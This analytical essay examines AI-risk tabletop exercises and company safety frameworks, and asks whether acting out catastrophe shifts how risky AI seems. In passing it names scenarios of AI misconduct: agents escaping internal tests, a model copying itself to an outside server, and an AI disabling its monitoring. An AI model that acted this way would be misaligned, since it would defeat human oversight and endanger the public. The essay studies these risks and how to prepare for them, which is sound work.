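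Rulings are the most visible way for a moderator to steer an exercise. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players had to accept the ruling and move on. It may have been right, but people who study China could argue about it for a long time.

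The rules can also steer players, and less visibly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They then report, as an insight for policymakers, that governments usually fail to keep up. That may well be true in the real world, but the game isn't strong evidence for it because the designers built it into the rules. The game can show whether players who face such a situation find a way out, and most of these players didn't.

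The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They say they wanted the experience of playing to lead players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought. If a player then starts to forecast faster progress, that is the effect the designers intended, and an organiser shouldn't count it as the player's independent discovery.

The designers' best reply is that the game's sped-up timeline proved surprisingly accurate, to their "chagrin". Players who adopted it in 2020 would have made better forecasts than if they had used the designers' own median estimates. This counts in the game's favour, but being right about the speed of AI doesn't make the facilitators right about Taiwan, or about whether governments would keep a treaty.

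Players often objected that it was unrealistic for one company to become rich enough to control what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed the exercise, discuss this objection under common misconceptions. They concede that the players may have judged the market realistically, but suggest that players may also have found extreme scenarios hard to imagine. A sceptical engineer who raised the same objection in a company exercise might reasonably wonder whether anyone would treat it as an argument.

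The exercises can still be useful. Someone has to decide what happens when a player launches a cyberattack, and a facilitator with no views about AI would probably decide badly. Military wargames sometimes leave these decisions to separate adjudicators, which helps when players might doubt the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to design and run AI role-plays so that people can compare the results. If facilitators who disagree about AI risk ran the same scenario and players drew similar lessons, it would be much harder to attribute those lessons to the facilitator's views.

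### Does a race game teach that racing is inevitable?

A race game might both frighten lab staff and give them a reason to continue their work. *Intelligence Rising* puts players in race-like conditions, gives each team its own way to win, and lets everyone cheat in secret. Players read in the briefing slides that the game will expose them to dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". An engineer who already suspects that rivals would never slow down could become more convinced after watching the other teams race for five hours.

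The designers would reject that lesson. Avin and colleagues hoped from early on that the game would promote "shared visions for beneficial AI", and the later paper states that AI has no predetermined path. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chance of a good outcome comes from years of building trust, followed by an international agreement with rigorous compliance checks. Based on a handful of games, they are also optimistic that people will come to see that human survival may depend on coordination, but this is weaker than expecting people to coordinate successfully.

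But the facilitators learned this by comparing dozens of games, and most players see only one. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. Even a team that complied typically had to roll dice at the end. Someone who played a typical game would have good reason to conclude that cooperation is desirable but has no hope of succeeding.

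Designers can spend a lot of time around race exercises and still think that a race is avoidable. Tabletop exercises informed both *AI 2027* and the same team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to avoid the race. In it, the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call this a recommendation and say that it is plausible enough to aim for. However, these designers had thought about the subject for years and had every opportunity to look for a way out between games.

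A single-session exercise would need to build in that opportunity. After a race has ended badly, the facilitator could take everyone back to the last point when a pause was possible and let them play it again. Or the game could begin with an agreement already in force, and the players would have to maintain it while one company falls behind and another appears to be cheating. Lab engineers would then practise checking a rival's compliance, which some of them might one day have to do.

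## How do AI companies use such exercises?

AI companies have said little about their own exercises. The few known to outsiders prepare people for a crisis or help them find ways a model could cause one. None seems aimed at changing engineers' minds.

### Rehearsing a public revolt

On 9 October 2026, Curi reported in Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which a catastrophic AI event leads to a public and political revolt. The executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone finding a new way to misuse a model that is already public.

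The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would then move fast to shut down AI but would struggle because many members know little about the technology, the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many capable models. The planners therefore focus mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

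So the executives are practising for the reaction to a catastrophe more than for the catastrophe. An executive could leave with an excellent plan for a congressional hearing without having thought any further about whether to release the next model. The exercise probably won't alarm them much, because many top AI researchers and executives already believe a major incident is inevitable, and many insiders told Axios they expect one within six to twelve months.

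A spokesperson for OpenAI said that in its preparedness exercises "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that the company uses these scenarios to prepare for a variety of circumstances and doesn't treat them as inevitable, but did not say who is on the teams. It matters a lot whether they include the engineers who train the models or only the staff who would respond after an incident. Anthropic declined to comment.

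### What the companies promise in writing

Each of the big AI companies publishes a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The current ones are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026); Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind; Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect in June. The table lists what each company promises. Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how a model could contribute to a disaster.

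| Company | Drills | Threat modelling | Staff training | Who takes part in assessing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None found | Develops threat models and risk scenarios | Regular, to guard against insider threats | Staff, with outside experts and governments where appropriate |
| Anthropic | None found, though an earlier version promised them | Covers threat models in regular risk reports | None found | In-house experts, with comments from other staff |
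| Google | None found | Develops scenarios for each area of risk | None found | Internal and outside experts as needed |
| Meta | None found | Periodic exercises, including workshops | None found | Staff from several disciplines, company leaders and outside experts where appropriate |
| xAI | None found | Develops risk scenarios | None found | Staff, possibly with expert panels and public consultations |

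None of the companies appears to promise a survey of its own staff. xAI mentions surveys, community consultations and "participatory research methods", but it would use them to study how its models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

A company with a gap in the table may still run drills. OpenAI told Axios about its preparedness exercises, yet its framework mentions only a plan for responding to safety incidents and a possible review after each one. OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

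Meta comes closest to promising a participatory futures exercise. Its threat-modelling exercises generally start with workshops in which experts look for catastrophic outcomes, or routes to them, that the company hasn't considered. If they find any, Meta designs new tests to check whether its models could contribute. As in a premortem, participants have to explain a failure that hasn't happened yet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' policies and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a weakness that Meta's workshops address.

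But Meta's framework covers an outcome only if someone can trace a causal path to it that the company can simulate. The outcome must also be catastrophic, be impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either happen all at once or be impossible to remedy. Suppose an engineer at a workshop worries that AI agents will gradually take over so much of the company's work that nobody can check it. This worry might fail the last test, because no disaster happens on any particular day and the company could in theory reverse the change. Meta says it deals with gradual harms through other processes. The criteria make the workshop's results easier to test, but participants may also learn to keep quiet about dangers they can't yet describe precisely.

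Google's security measures may include red-teaming (attacking a company's own systems to find weaknesses) that imitates well-resourced hackers. This is also a kind of exercise, but it mainly tests the systems and the people who defend them. A researcher who trains models might never hear about it.

### The drills Anthropic used to promise

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included a promise to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios". It listed three kinds of incident. The company might have to pause training because a model had become too capable for its existing safeguards, someone might compromise a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or users might find a severe way around a released model's safeguards.

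The July 2026 version has no such promise. Anthropic probably removed it when rewriting the whole policy in February 2026. I would most want to know about the pause exercise, because staff might have practised stopping their own work, which no team in *Intelligence Rising* did at the end of the race. But the old policy doesn't specify who would take part, and if only a few executives did, engineers would have had no such practice.

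Anthropic may still run these exercises. It says it wants the policy to stay focused on its most central measures, and it publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. That law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company with a good programme of drills might therefore prefer to leave it out of its framework. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, which they say makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

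Under its current policy, Anthropic mostly promises its employees reports to read. Its experts write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive this feedback before they approve the report. At least 200 employees, less than 4% of the staff, then get the full version. Other staff with regular security clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July, Anthropic promised them the full version too.

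An engineer who spends a day looking for holes in a risk report does more than sit through a talk, and may learn more about the company's real models than they would from an invented scenario. But they don't have to make decisions under time pressure while a colleague disagrees, so they get little practice at objecting.

The training in these documents has even less to do with catastrophic risk. OpenAI lists its regular training under insider threats, next to staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. In 2025 Anthropic's policy included mandatory security training for every employee on topics such as strong passwords. This may help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but employees could complete it without thinking about what the model might do.

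### A healthy risk culture

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further into how staff should think and behave. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, agree to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for large-scale risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

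In the Code's examples of this, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess the risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to be honest about them. Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them, and understand the framework. Other examples concern reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

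A company could ask these survey questions before and after an exercise to see whether staff had become more willing to speak up. But the survey is only an example in the Code, so a company can sign without running one, and the list doesn't include exercises at all. The questions also don't cover how likely staff think a catastrophe is, so a company would score well if its staff felt free to raise concerns but had none.

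OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks both refer to the Code, and neither mentions a staff survey. OpenAI describes its framework as a public summary of the one it maintains under the Code. The fuller document might mention a survey, but that doesn't help an outsider who wants to know what OpenAI's engineers think.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance score, along with matters such as audits and board oversight. The median governance score was 20%, but each score averages the six parts and can hide a good or bad result on any one of them.

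A company that matched its best competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which exceeded the median by more than in any of the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist in other industries, while some of the science needed to analyse AI risks does not yet exist. If they're right, companies could improve their risk culture fairly quickly by copying others' practices.

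These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a lab with a well-written policy would score well even if its staff were frightened, and very frank meetings would not make up for a vague policy. The five companies in the table have also published new frameworks since they were scored, so the scores are a poor guide to their current promises.

### Which purposes do these exercises serve?

Most of the known exercises are for training, including OpenAI's and the drills that Anthropic used to promise. The executives rehearsing a revolt are also training, although much of what they practise is political. Meta's workshops are among the exercises used to identify what could go wrong.

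No AI company has publicly described an exercise of its own meant to change engineers' views. The closest examples are the four *Intelligence Rising* games that outside researchers ran for AI companies.

Companies publish some of what they learn from looking for failures. Meta lists the outcomes and routes that its threat modelling produced, including one in which an AI disables or corrupts the systems monitoring it. Outside experts can check this list for gaps. However, it does not show whether any workshop participants left much more worried and asked to change teams, or whether they all carried on as before.

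Company exercises could still change what staff believe, even if nobody planned it, but people outside the companies can't measure such an effect. A company that judges a drill by how quickly staff respond would itself have little reason to ask them about extinction.

### Can an employer run a fair exercise?

An employer has a stake in what its staff conclude from an exercise. The executives in Curi's report want lawmakers to understand AI, but they also want to influence the laws that would bind their companies. Staff who rehearsed the same scenario might mostly learn to defend the company's position.

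Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. Suppose an employee who believes this writes a tabletop exercise in which the players may pause training for three months. They pause, a careless rival overtakes them, and the rival's model causes a catastrophe. The employee has sincerely described what they expect, but the players have now watched a pause fail and may find it harder to argue for one at work. If the rival had paused too, the players might have drawn the opposite lesson.

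Anthropic may be right about what would happen, but a scripted ending isn't evidence for it. Another writer could just as easily write a story in which the company's monitoring catches the rogue model in time, which would reassure staff about untested safeguards.

A company could also run exercises to improve its reputation. If it announced that hundreds of staff had rehearsed a catastrophe, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had taken the session seriously or fixed anything afterwards. So far, companies don't seem to have tried very hard to get such publicity. The executives' rehearsals were private, and Anthropic wouldn't discuss them when a reporter asked. That makes me less worried about publicity stunts, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how good the exercises are.

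Employers also have advantages over outside groups in running these exercises. They can build a scenario from their actual models, logs and emergency plans, some of which they don't show to all of their own staff. They can also act on what they learn. If participants discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a training run, an executive taking part can change that the next morning, while an outside group can only recommend the change. Outside facilitators can also steer a story, just as employers can.

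How much the conflict of interest matters depends on what the exercise is for. A company and the public both want a stolen model back quickly, so I see little problem with a company running its own drill for that. Their interests start to diverge when staff look for new dangers, since finding one could delay a launch. They diverge most when the exercise is about whether to launch at all, because the employer has a large financial interest in one answer.

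Anthropic already has a conflict-of-interest standard for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the review team's income may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, has to approve the choice. Under this standard, an employee who holds stock could not facilitate an exercise. That seems about right for an exercise about pausing, but it would be excessive for a drill about stolen weights.

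Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers its risk reports with almost nothing removed, under an agreement to keep the secret parts confidential. It calls this process an experiment. If it works, a facilitator could sign the same agreement, which could address the objection that outsiders can't see enough to write a realistic scenario.

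## Why might acting out a catastrophe change how likely it seems?

People who act out a scripted disaster may leave thinking a real one is more likely, even though the script is not evidence that one is coming. Psychologists have found several ways this could happen. They mostly studied students and smokers who were judging elections, everyday events or their own health, so their findings are better for explaining why an engineer's estimate might change than for predicting by how much.

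### Easy to picture, easy to believe

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but this made no further difference. Asking players to work out how a disaster came about may therefore add little to the effect of picturing it.

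In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. An exercise might likewise make engineers more likely to say that a disaster will happen without changing the probability they give for it. A survey that included only one of these two measures could therefore mislead.

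Carroll explained both results with the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can bring it to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, had tested it in experiments with 877 people. More common things were generally easier to bring to mind, but other factors also affected how easily people could do this, which led to systematic errors in their judgments.

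Imagining an event can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) describes earlier work by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. Subscribing to cable is much easier than telling a manager to stop a launch, so the effect on behavior may not carry over to lab staff.

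Players in a tabletop exercise return to the same disaster round after round, and repeatedly imagining a good or bad event seems to make it feel more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew well. The researchers combined these at random and asked the students to imagine a good, bad or neutral encounter for each combination. The next day the students imagined some encounters once and others four times, and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5. Bad encounters averaged 2.27 after one imagining and 2.77 after four. Ratings for good encounters also rose, while those for neutral ones barely changed.

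Plausibility rose most in students who also found the repeated scenes more arousing, easier to imagine and more detailed. A good facilitator gives a scene all three qualities, but the study had only 30 students, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

Repeatedly imagining an event seems to make people think it more likely only when they are unsure whether it will happen. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, asked 32 young adults to imagine everyday events, such as a bike ride, that clearly did or didn't fit their plans for the next month. Imagining the events three times added detail but didn't change belief that they would happen. In a second experiment, 69 people imagined five events they were sure about and five they were unsure about. Belief rose only for the uncertain events, where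 the odds of a higher rating were 75% greater after the third imagining than after the first. For example, if 30% of the first ratings had been 5 or more out of 7, about 43% of the third ratings would have been.

Ratings for the events people were sure about were already high, so they may have had little room to rise. But ratings for the implausible events in the first experiment had plenty of room, and they didn't rise either.

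Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) also found a limit in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*. They studied 187 students with personal goals such as graduating. Repeatedly imagining achieving those goals did not raise students' estimates of their chances any more than searching for rotated letters on a screen did. This fits the earlier result, since people know a lot about their own goals, but imagining success may also differ from imagining disaster.

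So an engineer who has argued about loss of control for years and settled on a probability of 5% or 50% may leave an exercise with the same number. The effect should be stronger in someone who has never made up their mind. However, people in these experiments could judge an imagined event by their own plans, and no one can judge that way whether an AI system will escape. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues also mention evidence that ease of thinking sways people more when a matter has little personal relevance. An exercise could therefore change the estimate of an engineer who regards catastrophe as another team's problem more easily than that of one who works on containment.

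### Hard to picture, easy to dismiss

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease could raise or lower how likely people thought they were to catch it, depending on how easily they could picture it. Someone who tries and fails to imagine an event may take that as a sign that it won't happen.

Most people can picture a city without water, but it is much harder to picture, step by step, how a program on a server would gain power over governments. A player who spends an afternoon in an AI exercise trying and failing to picture this may leave less worried. So may a player who easily outwits a colleague playing a superintelligence. Adler's experience playing the AI suggested this second risk.

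A long list of causes can have a similar effect. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found, across seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, that telling people more about the causes of an outcome can make it seem less likely. Meta's threat-modelling workshops could therefore accidentally reassure the people who search for new routes to catastrophe. Thirty far-fetched routes might make catastrophe seem less likely than a single route that everyone can picture clearly. Yet if each of the thirty had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%.

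### Talking yourself into it

People can also persuade themselves by arguing a case. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises two studies that Janis and King published in the mid-1950s. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view, and moved further than people who only heard the speech. One likely reason is that improvisers look for arguments on one side only and pick those they find convincing.

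In 1965, Janis and Mann tried a much more frightening version. In a 1973 review for smoking clinics, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Keutzer describe how women who smoked played a patient seeing a doctor about a nagging cough. Each woman learned that she had a malignant tumour, that she needed surgery immediately, and that her outlook was poor even with it. Schwartz reports in *A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods* that the role-players afterwards smoked 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day, while women who only heard a tape smoked 4.8 fewer, almost half the reduction.

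Schwartz left Janis and Mann's role-play experiment out of a list of 62 programmes because they had not stated how many women quit. That number matters because smokers who only cut down often slip back. Schwartz cites a finding by Lynch that half relapsed within three months, compared with 9% of those who had stopped completely. Lichtenstein and Keutzer, who were enthusiastic about role-play, admit that other studies with smokers, including one of their own, found considerably smaller effects than Janis and Mann did.

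The women also played someone very like themselves, threatened by a danger they already faced. An engineer who plays a Chinese minister has much less in common with the role.

The role a person plays also determines which view they talk themselves into. In a race game, someone playing a company's chief executive may spend hours arguing that a rival would be more dangerous. If Janis and King's result carries over, that player will leave more sympathetic to racing, even if the game ends in disaster. Lichtenstein and Keutzer called movement towards the acted position "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with the modest results they had just described. But their advice to swap roles seems sensible. They suggested that smokers take turns playing a worried parent and a teenager who has just started smoking. An AI company could have the same engineer argue for a launch and then against it.

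Swapping might also help with a related effect on decisions. According to *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025), people who imagine one option become more likely to choose it, so an exercise in which players rehearse only the launch, or only the pause, gives that option an advantage it may not deserve. Nobody yet knows whether imagining several options avoids this.

### Assuming it has already happened

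The premortem relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington used this method in the 1989 experiment that Collins checked. People who treated an event as certain gave more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible.

Treating a failure as certain changes the question people have to answer. An engineer asked whether a launch could go badly wrong can answer "probably not" and stop there. If the exercise leader announces that it did go wrong, the engineer has to come up with a reason.

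Still, treating failure as certain may not have much effect by itself. *Improving Planning* describes an experiment in which 72 people checked their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from simply asking people to look for problems.

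The other experiment in the same work was more promising. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of checking plans. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls, fixated less and took no longer. This fits Klein's claim that a premortem also makes a team alert to early signs of trouble. An engineer could become more alert without thinking a catastrophe any more likely.

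*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success. But they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

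Engineers at an AI lab who explain a catastrophe could blame outside causes, such as investors, a careless rival or Congress, and leave more worried about AI but more comfortable with their own work. The participants in these studies worked alone on their own goals, whereas colleagues might challenge such excuses or share them. A facilitator could counter the excuses by asking for at least one cause that somebody in the room could have prevented.

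### Fear and having something to do

Some smoking clinics showed films of chest operations to frighten people into quitting. Lichtenstein and Keutzer warned that extreme fear often makes smokers defensive and sometimes leaves them more attached to their original position, especially if they don't believe they can stop. They advised clinics not to frighten smokers without also teaching them ways to control the habit.

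Kim Witte later built a similar idea into the extended parallel process model. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and whether it affects them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. Otherwise they ask whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. People who think they can act try to control the danger. The others try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the threat or resigning themselves to it.

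Engineers who have just watched a fictional model escape could feel helpless for different reasons. One engineer might think that stopping the training run would have worked, but that no manager would have listened. That engineer needs to know who can stop a run and how to reach them at night. Another might expect managers to listen but a rival company to build the same model anyway. Knowing whom to call wouldn't help this engineer, who would need some reason to think that other companies might pause too.

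In a survey after the exercise, an engineer in denial might give a lower probability of catastrophe than before, but so might one who found the scenario unconvincing. An engineer who has given up might give a much higher probability and change nothing at work, so an organiser who saw the average rise could easily mistake resignation for success.

Smokers can reduce the danger to themselves by quitting, but no single engineer can do that with AI, so lab staff may be more likely than smokers to feel resigned to the danger. Organisers shouldn't try to prevent this by ending every session with the team catching the model just in time, because players could then leave feeling capable of something they have never done outside the game.

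### A story can feel likelier than its parts

Suppose that in an exercise, a company trains a model with goals the company didn't intend, and its tests miss the problem. The model copies itself to an outside server, nobody shuts the copy down, and the copy causes a disaster. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

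Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable, but it does add detail, and in the experiments on repeated imagining, more detail was associated with stronger belief. Each step is also more likely than not, which can make the ending feel more likely than not.

The format of an exercise can make this worse. The facilitator usually uses cards to establish that the early steps have happened, because there would be no game without them. If the players start with a copy already on an outside server, only two steps remain, and the chance of disaster from there is 49%. A player who leaves thinking the odds were about even is right about the game, but would be wrong to apply that number to the real world, where the earlier steps are still in doubt.

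The 17% deserves some suspicion too, because it depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step. At 50% per step the answer would be 3%, and at 90% it would be 59%. People who multiply the chances can also forget that each one depends on what has already happened. A model clever enough to fool the company's tests is probably also good at hiding a copy of itself, so the later steps may be more likely than they seem when judged separately.

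The 17% covers only one story. If two other stories each have a 5% chance, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of the three happens is 27%. Players who act out one story may overestimate its likelihood and forget the others.

### Correction or distortion?

A player who leaves more worried may be judging the risk more accurately. People who judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind tend to underrate a kind of disaster that has never happened, because they have no examples to remember. Picturing one could partly correct this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an escape and hacking by AI agents. An engineer who had read that scenario on a card a month earlier might have dismissed it as absurd.

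But the same reasoning would justify raising the estimate for anything nobody has pictured, including disasters that will never happen. Carroll's students had no special information about Carter or Ford, and only one of the two could win. Their forecasts still differed according to which victory Carroll had asked them to imagine.

Szpunar and Schacter's results also look a little more like distortion. After students had imagined encounters four times, they found bad ones about as plausible as neutral ones. Yet when the researchers asked half of the students about daily life over the next five years, those students expected only 18% of their experiences to be bad and 44% to be neutral. This isn't conclusive, since an event can be plausible without being common.

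An organiser could use Carroll's design to find out which is happening. Half of the staff would act out a catastrophe, and the other half would act out an equally vivid scenario in which the safeguards hold. If each group leaves thinking its own ending is more likely, the script probably caused the change. If both groups leave worried because they found the same real gap in the company's emergency plans, they have learned something true.

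Surveys by Fox and Levav, reported in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, suggest another check. If a familiar event is more likely to happen than an unfamiliar one, it must also be less likely not to happen. Fox and Levav found that people break this rule because they favour the familiar event whichever way the question is put. After an exercise about a rogue model, an organiser could ask some players whether a rogue model or an AI-designed virus is more likely to cause a disaster in the next ten years, and ask other players which is more likely *not* to. If both groups mostly choose the rogue model, the exercise has made it more familiar without giving anyone a better estimate.

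Comparing forecasts with events would be better still. Nobody can usefully do that for extinction, but staff could estimate the chance that each of twenty smaller incidents, such as a model escaping from a test, will happen within a year. Suppose they give each incident a 10% chance before the exercise and 30% after it. If six of the twenty happen, the exercise made their forecasts more accurate. If only one does, it misled them. Even staff who forecast escapes well could still be badly wrong about what follows from them.

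Gallop and Bischoff came close to such a test in their torpedo fuse experiment. They took the plan from a real project, so they knew what had gone wrong. Collins reports that the premortem teams did better than the brainstorming teams at spotting the rare, serious problems that the original planners had missed. An AI company could do the same with its own past incidents by giving the plans to staff who don't know what happened and seeing which kind of exercise leads them to the real failure and which to frightening ones that never occurred.

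## Do measured beliefs about risk shift, and do they stay shifted?

In studies, people's answers about risk usually shift after a session on a possible catastrophe, though none of these studies involved AI lab staff. The average change is modest and comes mostly from people who knew little about the subject or weren't very worried about it beforehand. Little is known about whether the change lasts, because researchers have nearly always asked their last question within minutes or days of the session.

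### How far people move in an afternoon

The best-measured comparable exercise is World Climate, in which participants play delegates to the UN climate talks and try to agree on a plan that keeps warming well below 2°C. After each round, the facilitator enters their pledges into a computer model, which immediately shows how warm the world would get. The first round always falls short, in the organisers' experience, and the delegates are often surprised by how little their pledges achieve. They then negotiate again. A session lasts 1.5 to 3 hours, including a debrief.

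In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues studied 39 of these sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, who ranged from schoolchildren to executives on business courses, 858 filled in usable surveys before and after. The researchers combined answers about worry, fear, anger and personal importance into an "urgency" score from 0 to 1, which rose on average from 0.74 to 0.79, an effect size of 0.38. Intention to act, which included cutting one's own emissions and taking political action, rose from 0.81 to 0.85, an effect size of 0.28.

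Urgency is only part of risk perception. The score doesn't include how likely people think a disaster is, so someone could become more frightened of climate change without thinking a disaster is more likely. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the researchers ran sessions themselves.

The study dealt with self-selection quite well. About 44% of participants had to attend for a course unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of participants who chose to come. That is mildly encouraging for a lab where a manager requires staff to take part. But the surveys were still voluntary, and people who completed both had started with a stronger intention to act than those who skipped the second.

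For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

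The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates the change. As Kestin and Soares explain in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The ranges also hide changes at the bottom of the scale, since a person who went from 0.1% to 4% would have ticked "under 5%" both times.

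Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group and no follow-up. Kestin and Soares can't rule out a demand effect. They argue that people really changed their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them. But someone going along with the speaker might also tick "very confident". Confidence rose most among people who had heard little about the subject before, and an hour with one advocate, even a well-questioned one, is weak grounds for becoming much surer about the end of humanity.

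### Feeling close to a risk and wanting something done about it

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of an exercise from the effect of being asked twice. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran two such experiments with software that helps people write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. The software asks about a person's circumstances and writes an opening from the answers. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while an AI model offers short suggestions that they can accept or ignore.

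The first experiment had 1,007 American adults and used stories about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second had 894 people and used stories about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write a story about the issue, to read one written by an expert, or to use the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

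Writing about the risk made it feel closer in both experiments. Compared with reading, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 64% of the writers felt closer to the risk than the average reader. Compared with unrelated writing, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90.

Attitudes to policy were less predictable. Support for more satellite protection was 0.54 standard deviations higher among people who wrote the story than among those who read it, and 0.67 higher than among those who wrote about something else. For science funding, the differences were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

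Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of people's attitudes to science funding than to satellite security. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers changed the attitude questions between the experiments, using two for science funding and seven for satellites. They checked several other explanations and found less support for them, but could not rule them all out.

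Staff at a frontier lab hear about catastrophic AI risk all the time, so for them it is probably more like science funding than satellite security. An exercise might therefore make the danger feel very close without much changing their safety attitudes, such as how long they think a launch should wait for more testing.

Participants' complaints suggest two other ways an exercise can fail to connect feeling to policy. In the science funding experiment, about 13% of those with a substantive complaint said they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of funding. An engineer who spends an afternoon imagining their family without water might also stop thinking about what their company should have done. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved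 more in that experiment than in the science funding one, so a few doubters needn't ruin an exercise. But a detail that makes a scene vivid for one player can give another a reason to reject the whole scenario.

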